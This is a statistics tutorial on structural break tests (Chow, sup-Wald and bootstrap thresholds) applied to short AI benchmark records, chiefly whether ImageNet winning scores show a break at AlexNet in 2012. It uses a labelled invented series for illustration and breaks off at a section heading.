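# Structural break tests on short records of AI performance, and what they can say about 2012

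## What a structural break is and what a test for one needs

A structural break is a change at some date in the parameters of the trend that generates a series. Economists have tested for such changes since about 1960, mostly in series like national output. The same tests apply in principle to any dated measurements, including AI systems' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule.

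The date of most interest for AI is 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) calls the year a "turning point". *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, by the historian Hsu (2025), says that improvements were marginal in the contest's first two years, and that almost no leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

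A field can change its methods completely and keep improving at the old rate. The change in methods therefore leaves open whether performance trends also changed around 2012, and whether a statistical test could detect such a change.

### A record series and four models of it

A state-of-the-art record is a result better than every earlier published result on the same benchmark, and a record series lists only such results. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 such series from image and language benchmarks by shape. Of these, 460 grew more or less steadily, 378 flattened early, and 241 stagnated and then improved in a burst. Bursts are therefore fairly common, so a burst on one benchmark is weak evidence that a whole field changed course.

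The following series is invented. It gives the record error rate on an imaginary benchmark, with time t in years since January 2008.

| Date | t | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2008 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| Jul 2008 | 0.5 | 38.7 |
| Jul 2009 | 1.5 | 37.4 |
| Jan 2010 | 2.0 | 35.4 |
| Jan 2011 | 3.0 | 34.2 |
| Jul 2011 | 3.5 | 32.4 |
| Jul 2012 | 4.5 | 31.6 |
| Jan 2013 | 5.0 | 30.1 |
| Jan 2014 | 6.0 | 27.7 |
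| Jul 2014 | 6.5 | 26.9 |
| Jul 2015 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| Jan 2016 | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The simplest model is one straight line:

y = a + b·t + error

Here y is the error rate, a its level at the start and b the yearly change (negative, since errors fall). The last term collects whatever moves a single result off the trend, such as a lucky training run or a team that published late. To let the trend change at a date T, add a switch D that equals 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. Three further models follow:

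- Level shift: y = a + b·t + c·D + error
- Kink: y = a + b·t + d·(t − T)·D + error
- Both: y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

The coefficient c is a one-time jump. If errors fall by 2 points a year and c is −3, the field gains a year and a half of progress at once, then continues at its old pace, so its lead over the old trend stays constant. The coefficient d is a change in slope. If d is −1, the field improves by 3 points a year instead of 2, and its lead over the old trend grows by a point every year. The model with both terms fits a separate line on each side of T.

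Economists make the same distinction. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) modelled the crash of 1929 as a change in level and the slowdown of US output after 1973 as a change in slope. For AI in 2012, "AlexNet was a big step" is a claim about the change in level, c. "Deep learning bent the trend" is a claim about the change in slope, d, and only results from the years after AlexNet bear on it.

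### Surplus points, size and power

A line can fit any two points perfectly, whatever process produced them, so it takes at least a third point to give any evidence of whether a line is the right description. The degrees of freedom are the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters. Each line has two parameters, so twelve points leave ten degrees of freedom for one line and eight for two. Four points, two on each side of T, leave none for two lines. The lines fit perfectly whether or not there was a break, so the fit cannot be used to test for one. ImageNet is close to this limit, since the contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered.

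The surplus points also provide an estimate of the scatter around the trend, which is the scale for judging any change. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the vertical distance of a point from the line. For the invented series, the best single line is 40.0 − 2.0·t, and its squared residuals sum to 2.13. Dividing that sum by the ten degrees of freedom and taking the square root gives a residual standard deviation, or sigma, of 0.46 points. Sigma is the typical distance of a result from the trend. A jump of 3 points is about 6.5 sigma here and would stand out, but it would be easy to miss on a benchmark where sigma is 3 points.

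The null hypothesis of a break test is that no break occurred, so c and d are both zero. This is true of the invented series, because each value is 40 − 2t plus an error of at most 0.6 points. The models with a break in January 2012 still fit better, as the middle column of sums below shows. The last column shows the sums for the same models when the series has a real break, created by lowering every result from July 2012 onwards by 3 points.

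| Model | Degrees of freedom | Squared residuals, no break | Squared residuals, jump of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10 | 2.13 | 5.13 |
| Level shift | 9 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Kink | 9 | 2.12 | 5.12 |
| Both | 8 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Adding a parameter never makes a least-squares fit worse, and each unnecessary one reduces the sum of squared residuals by about one sigma squared on average. Two unnecessary parameters should reduce it by about 0.42 here, and the actual reduction was 0.45. The level-shift model also estimates that errors rose by 0.8 points in 2012, which did not happen. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

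A test reports a break when the evidence for one passes a threshold. The test's size is how often it reports a break when there is none, and researchers usually set the nominal size at 5%. At that setting, a test run on a hundred benchmarks without breaks will still report about five breaks. The test's power is how often it reports a break of a given magnitude when there is one. Power rises with the magnitude of the break in sigmas and with the number of surplus points.

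The last column of the table also shows two less obvious limits on power. First, a single line can fit a jump fairly well by tilting. Its slope steepens from 2.0 to 2.5 points a year, and at these dates the tilt accounts for about three quarters of the variation that the jump creates, so only the remaining quarter counts against the one-line model. Second, the kink model misses the jump almost entirely, so a researcher who tests only for a kink can overlook a large level shift. Including both terms avoids this but uses up a degree of freedom. Casini and Perron (2018) point out in their review, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, that holding some coefficients fixed can give more precise estimates and more powerful tests. That helps only if those coefficients did stay fixed, which researchers can rarely establish from a short record.

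Hansen (1992) generated 2,000 artificial series modelled on annual US output growth from 1889 to 1987, with constant parameters, and tested them for instability at a nominal size of 10%. The tests on individual parameters gave false alarms in 11% and 8% of the series, close to the nominal 10%. In series where the persistence of growth from one year to the next did vary, the test for that parameter detected the variation only 30% of the time. Those series had 99 yearly observations, eight times as many as the invented record.

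### Where the date comes from

So far we have taken January 2012 as given. The 5% threshold for a single fixed date is valid only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen illustrates the problem with the oil shock of 1974. Economists "know" that it slowed output because they saw output slow down afterwards, so a test for a break in 1974 uses the data twice, once to pick the date and once to confirm it.

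The year 2012 has the same defect, because people single it out for AlexNet's score, which was so much better than the scores before it. A test for a break at 2012 in ImageNet scores is therefore partly a test of something already seen. The objection is much weaker for a speech or translation benchmark, because the date comes from outside the series. Even then, a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date, according to *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025). For example, a trend that broke in 2014 can easily produce a significant result in a test at 2012.

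### The scale of measurement

All four models assume that progress without a break is a straight line, and whether it is depends on the scale. Take a benchmark on which the error rate halves every two years:

| Year | Error (%) | Log (base 2) of error | Reciprocal: images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.3 | 20 |

On the logarithmic scale this is a straight line. In raw error, progress slows from 10 points a year to 2.5, and on the reciprocal scale it speeds up fourfold. A researcher who fits two lines to the raw errors will find a slowdown, and one who fits two lines to the reciprocals will find an acceleration. With enough data both results will be statistically significant, even though neither reflects an event at any date.

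The invented record, by contrast, is straight in raw error but bends towards faster progress on a logarithmic scale, because a drop of 2 points is 5% of the error rate at the start and more than 8% at the end. The scale also affects the scatter. The basic form of the test assumes that sigma is the same throughout, but half a point either way is trivial at 40% error and large at 2%.

The choice of scale changes the size of AlexNet's lead over the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this lead in years of progress at the earlier rate and finds 3 years in raw error, 4 in log error and 6 in the reciprocal of error. AI Impacts considers the last two scales more plausible because going from 50% to 49% error should be easier than halving an error of 2%. That is a sensible reason to doubt raw error, but it doesn't show which of the other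 two scales is better, and two earlier contests provide too little data to choose between them. The best protection is to fix the scale before looking for a break and then check whether the result holds on another one.

### Tests made for longer series

Hansen traces the idea of comparing one regression with two to Ronald Fisher's analysis of covariance in 1922, and credits Gregory Chow with applying it to stability over time. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. His test needs the date of the possible break to be fixed in advance. Chow was studying American demand for cars. According to Davidson's encyclopedia entry *Chow Test*, he checked a model built on data for 1921 to 1953 against the following four years and concluded that it still held.

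In the same year, Quandt (1960) considered the case where the break date is unknown. The natural approach is to test every possible date and keep the largest statistic, but this will tend to be larger than the statistic for a single date chosen beforehand. Quandt's sampling experiments confirmed that the usual chi-squared distribution does not apply to it. Few researchers used the method, because they had no distribution that did apply, until Andrews (1993) supplied a general theory in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998, and Boldea and Hall describe Bai and Perron's strategy as the most widely used for multiple breaks in models estimated by least squares.

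The later theory describes what happens as the number of observations grows large, and even a series that looks long can be too short for it. In a lecture example, Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, searched about 200 quarters of US output for a break at an unknown date. The large-sample theory gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a series without a break would produce a statistic that large less than 1% of the time. A bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic on many artificially resampled series, gave a p-value of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant. Boldea and Hall recommend always taking the threshold from a bootstrap.

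AI records are much shorter than that. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 51% have results from three or more dates. Three points are one more than a single line needs, and too few to fit separate lines before and after a break. The dates are also irregular. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that many leaderboards are not updated regularly and may lack newly released models. The simplest tests also assume independent errors, but successive records depend on one another because each must beat the last. The number of active benchmarks in the collection began to rise only in 2013, so most of these series have few or no results from before 2012.

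## The Chow test on ImageNet results, 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and each winner beat the one before, so the winning scores form a record series of eight points. These results made 2012 famous. The Chow test fits one line to all eight points, then separate lines to the results before 2012 and from 2012 onwards, and checks whether the two lines fit better than the single line by more than chance would explain.

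### The eight winning scores

Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the programs then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five was right.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Log (base 2) of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | 4.82 |
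| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 4.69 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 4.04 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 3.55 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 2.74 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 1.84 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 1.58 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25 | 1.17 |

The figures up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who built ResNet. The 2016 and 2017 figures come from ImageNet's official results for those years. A chart in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, by the organisers Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), shows the same eight values, rounded. The series ends in 2017 because the organisers retired the classification track after that year, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

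The organisers changed the object categories between 2010 and 2011 and again between 2011 and 2012, so the benchmark itself changed at the candidate break date. This complicates a test at 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* treats the years as comparable because the number of categories and images stayed the same, and the results of the older methods support this. The XRCE team, from Xerox's European research centre, won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and scored 27.1% in 2012, so the new categories do not seem to have been easier and can hardly explain the fall in the winning error rate to 16.4%.

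### The statistic and its assumptions

Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test in this form:

F = ((SSR pooled − SSR1 − SSR2) / k) / ((SSR1 + SSR2) / (n − 2k))

- SSR pooled is the sum of squared residuals around one line through all the points.
- SSR1 and SSR2 are the sums around the separate lines before and after the break.
- k is the number of parameters in each line, here 2 (a level and a slope).
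- n is the number of points, here 8.

The numerator of F is the improvement in fit from using two lines, divided by the number of extra parameters. The denominator estimates sigma squared from the scatter that remains around the two lines. If there is no break, both estimate sigma squared, so F is usually near 1. A large F means the second line removed more scatter than two unnecessary parameters normally would.

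The threshold comes from the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom, which here is F(2,4). Its 5% critical value is 6.94. With these degrees of freedom, the p-value is 1/(1 + F/2)². A result is significant at the 5% level only if one line leaves at least about 4.5 times as much squared error as two lines do.

The threshold is valid only if the break date was fixed beforehand and the errors are independent, with the same variance in both segments. In a sample this small, the errors should also be normally distributed, but the ordinary test depends much less on the shape of the distribution in a long series.

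Zivot also gives a large-sample version, which compares k times F with a chi-squared distribution. Stata's *estat sbknown* command uses the same distribution. On eight points this version is badly misleading. It lowers the p-value for the raw-error result below from 0.079 to 0.006.

### The test on log error

Let t be the number of years since 2010. The break falls at t = 2, and AlexNet belongs to the second segment. A slope of −1 in the base-2 logarithm of the error rate means that the error rate halves every year.

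1. Fit one line to all eight points. It is 5.07 − 0.577·t, and SSR pooled is 0.303.
2. Fit a line to 2010 and 2011. It is 4.82 − 0.128·t, and SSR1 is 0, because the segment has only two points.
3. Fit a line to 2012 to 2017. It is 5.20 − 0.604·t, and SSR2 is 0.187.
4. Put the sums into the formula: F = ((0.303 − 0 − 0.187)/2) / ((0 + 0.187)/4) = 0.058/0.047 = 1.24.

The p-value is 0.38, so the test does not come close to rejecting a single trend.

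Applying the same steps to raw error gives a single line of 26.3 − 4.04·t, with an SSR of 62.58. The lines before and after the break are 28.2 − 2.40·t and 20.1 − 2.86·t. Their combined SSR is 17.63, all of it from the second line. F is then (44.95/2)/(17.63/4) = 5.10. The table also includes the reciprocal of the error, which is the number of images per mistake.

| Scale | SSR, one line | SSR, two lines | F | p-value |
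|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log (base 2) of error | 0.303 | 0.187 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Raw error, in points | 62.58 | 17.63 | 5.10 | 0.079 |
| Images per mistake | 161.3 | 36.7 | 6.79 | 0.052 |

No scale gives a significant break at the 5% level, though the reciprocal scale comes very close. Its F statistic rises to 6.90 when the test uses the second decimal place that the organisers published for some of the scores.

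### Why a fivefold change in slope is not significant

The winning error fell by 8.5% from 2010 to 2011 and by about 34% a year from 2012 onwards, so the later slope is 4.7 times as steep on the log scale. The bend is easy to see on a graph, but the Chow test does not reject the hypothesis of no break, because the earlier slope is estimated from a single year's change.

A line fits the two scores before 2012 exactly, so the test has to estimate the scatter around the old trend from the later segment. Sigma in that segment is 0.22 halvings, so a typical winning score lies about 16% above or below the later trend. If scores in 2010 and 2011 scattered as much, the slope between them has a standard error of 0.31 halvings a year. A 95% interval for the old trend then runs from an error rate that nearly halves every year to one that rises by about 65% a year. The later slope of −0.604 lies well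 inside this interval.

Borrowing sigma is valid only if the two segments have equal variance, and two points are too few to check this. If older methods improved smoothly, the true sigma before 2012 was smaller and the test understates the evidence for a break. With a known sigma of 0.13 halvings in both segments, the same eight scores would have shown a significant break.

ResNet's result in 2015 also makes AlexNet's in 2012 look less unusual. ResNet's error of 3.57% was about 21% below the line for 2012 to 2017, and this gap accounts for 65% of SSR2. The test's denominator includes it as ordinary scatter. AlexNet's error is also 8% above the single line through all eight years, because the later results pull that line down steeply.

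The precision of the individual scores does not make the break test more precise. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* resampled the test images to obtain 99.9% intervals for the error rates, and found 16.04% to 16.80% for AlexNet and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up. AlexNet was clearly the better program, but those intervals measure the variation due to the choice of test photographs, while the break test needs the variation in how much a whole field improves from one year to the next. Only more contests before 2012, not more photographs, would have helped to measure that.

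### Why the raw-error result is not a near miss

The p-values of 0.079 and 0.052 mostly reflect the curvature of the series on these scales, so they provide little evidence of a break. For example, an error rate that falls by exactly 33% every year from 2010 to 2017 has no break on the log scale, but a Chow test at 2012 on its raw values gives an F of about 22, three times the critical value.

The actual series has the same shape. The winning error fell by 5 points from 2013 to 2014 and by less than 1 point from 2016 to 2017, when little error remained. The single line through the raw errors gives an error rate of −1.9% in 2017, and the single line on the reciprocal scale gives −3.2 images per mistake in 2010. A line on the log scale cannot give a negative error rate, so its F of 1.24 deserves the most weight of the three results.

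In the raw fit, most of the change in 2012 is a jump. The old line predicts an error of 23.4% for 2012, while the new one starts at 14.4%. The slopes are similar, at 2.4 points a year before 2012 and 2.9 after. The log fit shows a large change in slope as well as a large level shift, and eight data points are too few to tell which description is right.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful on every scale. After 2012 most teams adopted AlexNet's approach, so its advance carried over into later results. Park and colleagues also count 29 entries in 2012 and 172 in 2016, and the best of 172 attempts tends to beat the best of 29 even if the methods are equally good.

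### The predictive version

Sometimes one segment is too short to fit a line of its own, for example when a single new result has come in. Chow dealt with this case in the same article. The researcher fits a line to the long segment only and checks whether the remaining points are too far from it. For a single new point, this amounts to asking whether the point falls inside the line's prediction interval. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change*, writes the statistic in a form equivalent to this:

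F = ((SSR pooled − SSR long) / m) / (SSR long / (n long − k))

Here "SSR long" is the sum of squared residuals around the long segment's own line, "n long" is its number of points, and m is the number of points in the short segment. The critical value comes from the F distribution with m and (n long − k) degrees of freedom.

The Chow test cannot be used on ImageNet in the natural way, to predict AlexNet's score from the two earlier contests, because n long − k would be 2 − 2 = 0 and the formula would divide by zero. It can only be run backwards, using the line for 2012 to 2017 to predict the scores of 2010 and 2011.

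When the line is fitted to the six contests from 2012 onward and used to predict the two earlier ones, m is 2, n long is 6 and k is 2. On log error F = ((0.303 − 0.187)/2) / (0.187/4) = 1.24, and on raw error it is 5.10, the same values as in the standard test. The two versions agree whenever the short segment has as many points as the line has parameters, because a line fitted to that segment alone then fits perfectly, which makes SSR1 zero and the two formulas identical. The predictive version therefore adds no power here. With a third contest before 2012, the two results would differ.

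The misfit between the early results and the later trend comes mainly from 2010. Extended backwards on the log scale, the later trend gives error rates of 36.9% for 2010 and 24.2% for 2011. The winners' actual error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%, so the 2011 result is almost on the trend, while the 2010 winner did much better than the trend implies.

Dufour shows how to test each predicted point separately by giving it a dummy variable (a switch that is 1 for that point and 0 elsewhere). Neither 2010 nor 2011 is significant on log error. On raw error, 2011 lies 2.97 standard errors from its prediction, just past the single-point threshold of 2.78, while 2010 falls short of it at 2.52. Curvature would again produce this result, since a straight line through a flattening curve predicts earlier values that are too low. Single points can also decide the test result for a long series. When Dufour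 applied both Chow tests to an equation for US national output, he found a break at 1970, but neither test remained significant once he dropped 2 of the 28 later quarters.

### AlexNet's lead in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measured AlexNet's lead without a significance test. The method comes from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of sudden advances in technologies from bridges to explosives. It divides the new result's gain over the last one by the earlier yearly rate of improvement, then subtracts the time that actually passed.

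Raw error fell by 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet and by 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points with AlexNet. At the earlier rate, AlexNet's gain would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, a lead of about 3 years. The same calculation gives leads of 4 years on logs and 6 on reciprocals. AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it is at least 10 years ahead of the earlier trend and a large one if it is at least 100 years ahead, so AlexNet does not qualify on any of the three scales. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight.

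The 10-year threshold suits technologies with long histories better than it suits a benchmark. On raw error, no program could have passed it in 2012, because even a perfect score would have been a gain of 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress in one year, which is a lead of 9.75 years. Using the logarithm of error, AlexNet would have needed an error below about 9.7%, and using the reciprocal, below about 13.3%.

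The measure is also weak because it relies on a two-point trend. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous" and treats it as linear only for simplicity. Different results in 2010 would have changed the measure substantially. NEC won that year with 28.2% error, ahead of XRCE with 33.6%. If NEC had not entered, the earlier rate would have been 7.8 points a year, and AlexNet's lead in raw error would have shrunk from 3 years to about 0.2. If NEC had scored 27.2%, AlexNet would have passed the 10-year threshold on the reciprocal scale. The contest also drew only 15 entries in 2011, down from 35 in 2010, which may have reduced the gain on which the calculation depends.

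This calculation measures AlexNet's jump relative to the previous rate of progress and does not allow for scatter in the results. Unlike the Chow test, it uses no results from after 2012, so it cannot distinguish a one-time gain from the start of faster progress.

### Whether 2012 counts as a known date

The critical value of 6.94 does not strictly apply to ImageNet, because AlexNet's score is the reason for testing 2012. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes Turing Award winners Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest.

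Interest in 2012 as a break date depends partly on how well AlexNet scored. If it had finished fifth, few people would now ask whether the trend changed that year. There is a reasonable defence of the date that doesn't rely on scores, because the entry lists show that nobody submitted a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011 and that one team did in 2012. But other methods also made their first appearance in some year, and nobody proposes a break test for them.

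Hansen accepts a candidate break date taken from an outside event if the researcher can argue that the choice did not depend on the data, and the defence above is an attempt at that argument. He also describes splitting the sample at an arbitrary point, such as the middle, which avoids using the data to choose the date but may miss a break elsewhere.

On ImageNet, the middle split puts 2010 to 2013 in one segment and 2014 to 2017 in the other. This gives F = 2.0 (p = 0.25) on log error and F = 10.6 (p = 0.025) on raw error. Both F values are higher than those for 2012. Someone arguing that progress changed in 2014 could report the raw-error result as a significant break, but the curvature of the series explains it at least as well.

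Choosing the break date from the data can greatly raise the threshold for significance. Christiano (1988) measured this effect in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, using quarterly US output from 1948 to 1987. He generated 1,000 artificial series with the same persistence as the real one but no break, and computed F for a change in level and slope at each possible date. The textbook 5% critical value was 3.1. The correct value was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the sample, fixed in advance, because the textbook distribution fits such persistent series poorly. It rose to 10.2 for an investigator who picks the date with the largest F. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, well above the textbook value, but the series without a break produced a maximum that large slightly more than 40% of the time.

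Few people choose break dates by mechanical search. Christiano notes that investigators often look at a graph or follow the suggestion of others who have looked at one, and most people who use 2012 do the latter. His critical values do not carry over to eight annual scores, and no exact correction exists for such an informal choice. But picking a date for its striking result makes the p-value too small, so the correct values for 2012 are higher than 0.38 on logs and 0.079 on raw error. Any correction would therefore leave the failure to reject unchanged, though a significant result would have been hard to trust.

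For speech or translation benchmarks, 2012 comes from outside the series, but the researcher still has to justify using it, because deep learning reached different fields in different years and some accounts based on training compute start the era in 2010. A better candidate would be the year neural networks first appeared among a benchmark's entries, provided the researcher fixes that year from the entry lists before looking at the scores.

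## The search for an unknown break date in TasteVal, 2023 to 2026

The Chow test requires a break date, and on most benchmarks nobody has a good reason to prefer one date to another. In the sup-Wald test, also called the sup-F test, the researcher computes the Chow statistic at every date that leaves enough data points on each side, keeps the largest value, and compares it with a threshold high enough to account for the search across dates.

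In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied this test to a benchmark of how well language models design machine-learning experiments. They searched two measures of the same 17 models and found a significant break in one measure.

### The scan

The invented benchmark record for 2008 to 2016 shows how the scan works. It has twelve results, and requiring at least three on each side of the break leaves seven candidate dates. The table gives the Chow F at each date, both for the original record, which has no break, and for the version with a 3-point jump in July 2012.

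| Second line starts | F, no break | F, jump of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2010 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Jan 2011 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Jul 2011 | 0.08 | 1.78 |
| Jul 2012 | 1.08 | 8.23 |
| Jan 2013 | 0.01 | 2.26 |
| Jan 2014 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Jul 2014 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

The sup-F statistic is 1.08 for the record without a break and 8.23 for the record with one. The date with the largest F is also the least-squares estimate of the break date. The single line is the same in every row, so F is largest for the pair of lines with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

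The jump also raises F at the neighbouring dates, July 2011 and January 2013, because a split at either date puts only one result on the wrong side. With noisier data, one of them could easily have had the largest F.

### Critical values that allow for the search

The ordinary F thresholds are too low when the break date is searched for, as Christiano's simulations of US output showed. Counting the date as one more estimated parameter does not raise them enough. For a level, a slope and a date, it gives a chi-squared threshold of 7.81, but the correct large-sample threshold is 11.72. The usual theory assumes that every parameter has a true value, which the estimates approach as data accumulate. If there was no break, the date has no true value, and its estimate falls wherever noise makes a split fit best. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, as Zivot notes.

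Andrews derived the distribution that does apply in large samples. It is the distribution of the largest value, over all admissible λ, of

‖B(λ) − λ·B(1)‖² / (λ(1 − λ))

Here λ is the share of the observations before the break. B is a Brownian motion, the random path traced by a running sum of many small independent errors. It has one component for each parameter that may change. Subtracting λ·B(1) makes the path zero at both ends. At any single λ the ratio has the ordinary chi-squared distribution, so the thresholds are higher only because the test takes the maximum over λ.

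The 5% critical values below are for the Wald statistic. When the errors have equal variance, the Wald statistic is F multiplied by the number of changing parameters, so the last column shows half of each two-parameter value for comparison with F.

| Dates searched | One parameter | Two parameters | Two parameters, as F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed date (chi-squared) | 3.84 | 5.99 | 3.00 |
| Middle 20% (40% trimming) | 6.40 | 9.13 | 4.57 |
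| Middle 50% (25% trimming) | 7.87 | 10.78 | 5.39 |
| Middle 70% (15% trimming) | 8.68 | 11.72 | 5.86 |
| Middle 90% (5% trimming) | 9.71 | 12.80 | 6.40 |

Even a search limited to the middle fifth of the sample raises the critical value for the two-parameter statistic from 5.99 to 9.13. Widening the search to the middle 90% adds less than 4 points more.

Andrews published these values in a 2003 corrigendum. In his original 1993 table, the values for eight changing parameters were too small, so a nominal 5% test with 15% trimming gave false alarms 8.4% of the time. The corrigendum also recomputed the other entries with 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000, which lowered the one-parameter value at 15% trimming from 8.85, the figure in Zivot's notes, to 8.68.

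These are large-sample values, and the invented record shows that they can be badly wrong for twelve points. The jump gives a Wald statistic of 2 × 8.23 = 16.5, which exceeds Andrews's 1% value of 15.56 and so implies a p-value below 0.01. But the ordinary F distribution, with 2 and 8 degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of 0.011 for a single date fixed in advance, and searching seven dates cannot lower it.

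If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, each of the seven statistics has a 0.011 chance of exceeding 8.23. The chance that at least one does is at most seven times that, or 0.08, so the correct p-value is between 0.011 and 0.08.

### Trimming a short record

Trimming excludes candidate dates near the ends of the series, where one of the two lines would have too few points. Andrews recommended trimming 15% from each end when researchers have no information about where the break might be. Stata's command for this test, *estat sbsingle*, uses 15% by default.

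Setting the minimum on each side of a break as a percentage makes little sense for a very short record. With eight points, 15% is 1.2 points, fewer than the two needed to fit a line. A minimum number of points is safer. Jaffe and Sherburn required three models on each side, one more than a line needs. The same rule would exclude 2012 from an ImageNet series starting in 2010, since only two contests came before it, and the first date the search could consider would be 2013.

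This is a drawback of the sup-Wald test when the question is about 2012. Many benchmarks that deep learning transformed had only a few results beforehand. On such a benchmark, 2012 is not a candidate date, so the search can miss a break there or attribute it to a later year.

### Averaging the scan

The maximum uses only the highest point of the scan. Donald Andrews and Werner Ploberger proposed two alternatives in 1994 that use all of it. With W for the Wald statistic at each candidate date, they are:

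- Average: the mean of W over all candidate dates
- Exponential: the natural logarithm of the mean of exp(W/2)

For the record with the jump, the average statistic is 4.2 and the exponential statistic is 6.3. Each has its own critical values, so neither can be compared with 11.72. The average gives July 2012 the same weight as every other date, but in the exponential statistic that month contributes more than 99% of the sum. The exponential statistic therefore behaves much like the maximum when the scan has one high peak.

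The average test is optimal for small breaks and the exponential test for larger ones. A small break may raise W slightly at many dates without producing a clear peak, and averaging combines that weak evidence. Neither test estimates the break date, so a researcher who wants an estimate still has to find the date where W is highest.

According to the documentation of Stata's command, the maximum test has much less power than either the average or the exponential test. Simulations in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time* (El-Shagi and Giesen, 2010) suggest a smaller difference. In series of 100 observations with well-behaved errors, the maximum test found fewer breaks, mainly because its threshold was too strict. It gave false alarms at only about two thirds of the nominal rate, and its power was about the same as the others' after El-Shagi and Giesen corrected for this. The average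 test beat the exponential test by about 2 percentage points at the usual 5% level, but the exponential test did better at very strict levels.

The tests can also disagree on real data. Stata's example tests for a break in 222 quarters of the US federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate. The maximum gives a p-value of 0.044 and the average gives 0.147. Anyone who runs both and reports the smaller p-value is searching over tests as well as dates, and the critical values don't account for the search over tests.

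### Critical values from resampled series

A bootstrap replaces the table with a threshold made for the series at hand. For a trend, the steps are:

1. Fit one line to the whole series and keep the residuals.
2. Build an artificial series by adding randomly drawn residuals to the line, so that it has no break.
3. Run the same scan on it, with the same dates and trimming, and record the largest F.
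4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

This accounts for the number of points and their irregular dates, which a printed table cannot do. A trend is another reason to use it, because the tabulated values assume, as Boldea and Hall explain, that the average squared size of the regressors stays the same through the sample, whereas time is a regressor that keeps growing.

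Diebold and Chen (1996), in *Testing Structural Stability with Endogenous Breakpoint*, compared bootstrap thresholds with those from the large-sample approximation, focusing on small samples and on series in which each value depends on the last. Only the bootstrap thresholds were consistently accurate.

The ordinary bootstrap moves residuals freely between dates, so its artificial series have the same scatter throughout even when the real series does not. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, tested a remedy called the wild bootstrap, which keeps every residual at its own date and reverses its sign with probability one half. A noisy period therefore stays noisy in every artificial series.

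Each simulated series had 100 observations and no break in its coefficients, and the test had a nominal size of 10%. In half of the cases, the standard deviation of the errors tripled midway through the series. The table shows how often the test reported a break in the level, in the persistence (the share of one period's value that carries over to the next), or in both.

| Persistence | Scatter | Andrews's values | Ordinary bootstrap | Wild bootstrap |
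|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Constant | 11.1% | 10.4% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | Triples | 26.8% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | Constant | 30.1% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| 0.9 | Triples | 56.2% | 33.8% | 13.7% |

The ordinary bootstrap corrects for persistence but not for a change in scatter, while the wild bootstrap handles both fairly well. These series had no time trend and were far longer than most AI records, so the percentages do not apply directly to AI. Changes in scatter are still a concern there, because a benchmark's results often become more or less regular as the field grows.

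The wild bootstrap can also produce only a limited number of distinct F values on very short series. Eight residuals have 256 combinations of signs, and reversing all the signs leaves F unchanged, so there are at most 128 distinct values.

### Two measures from the same runs

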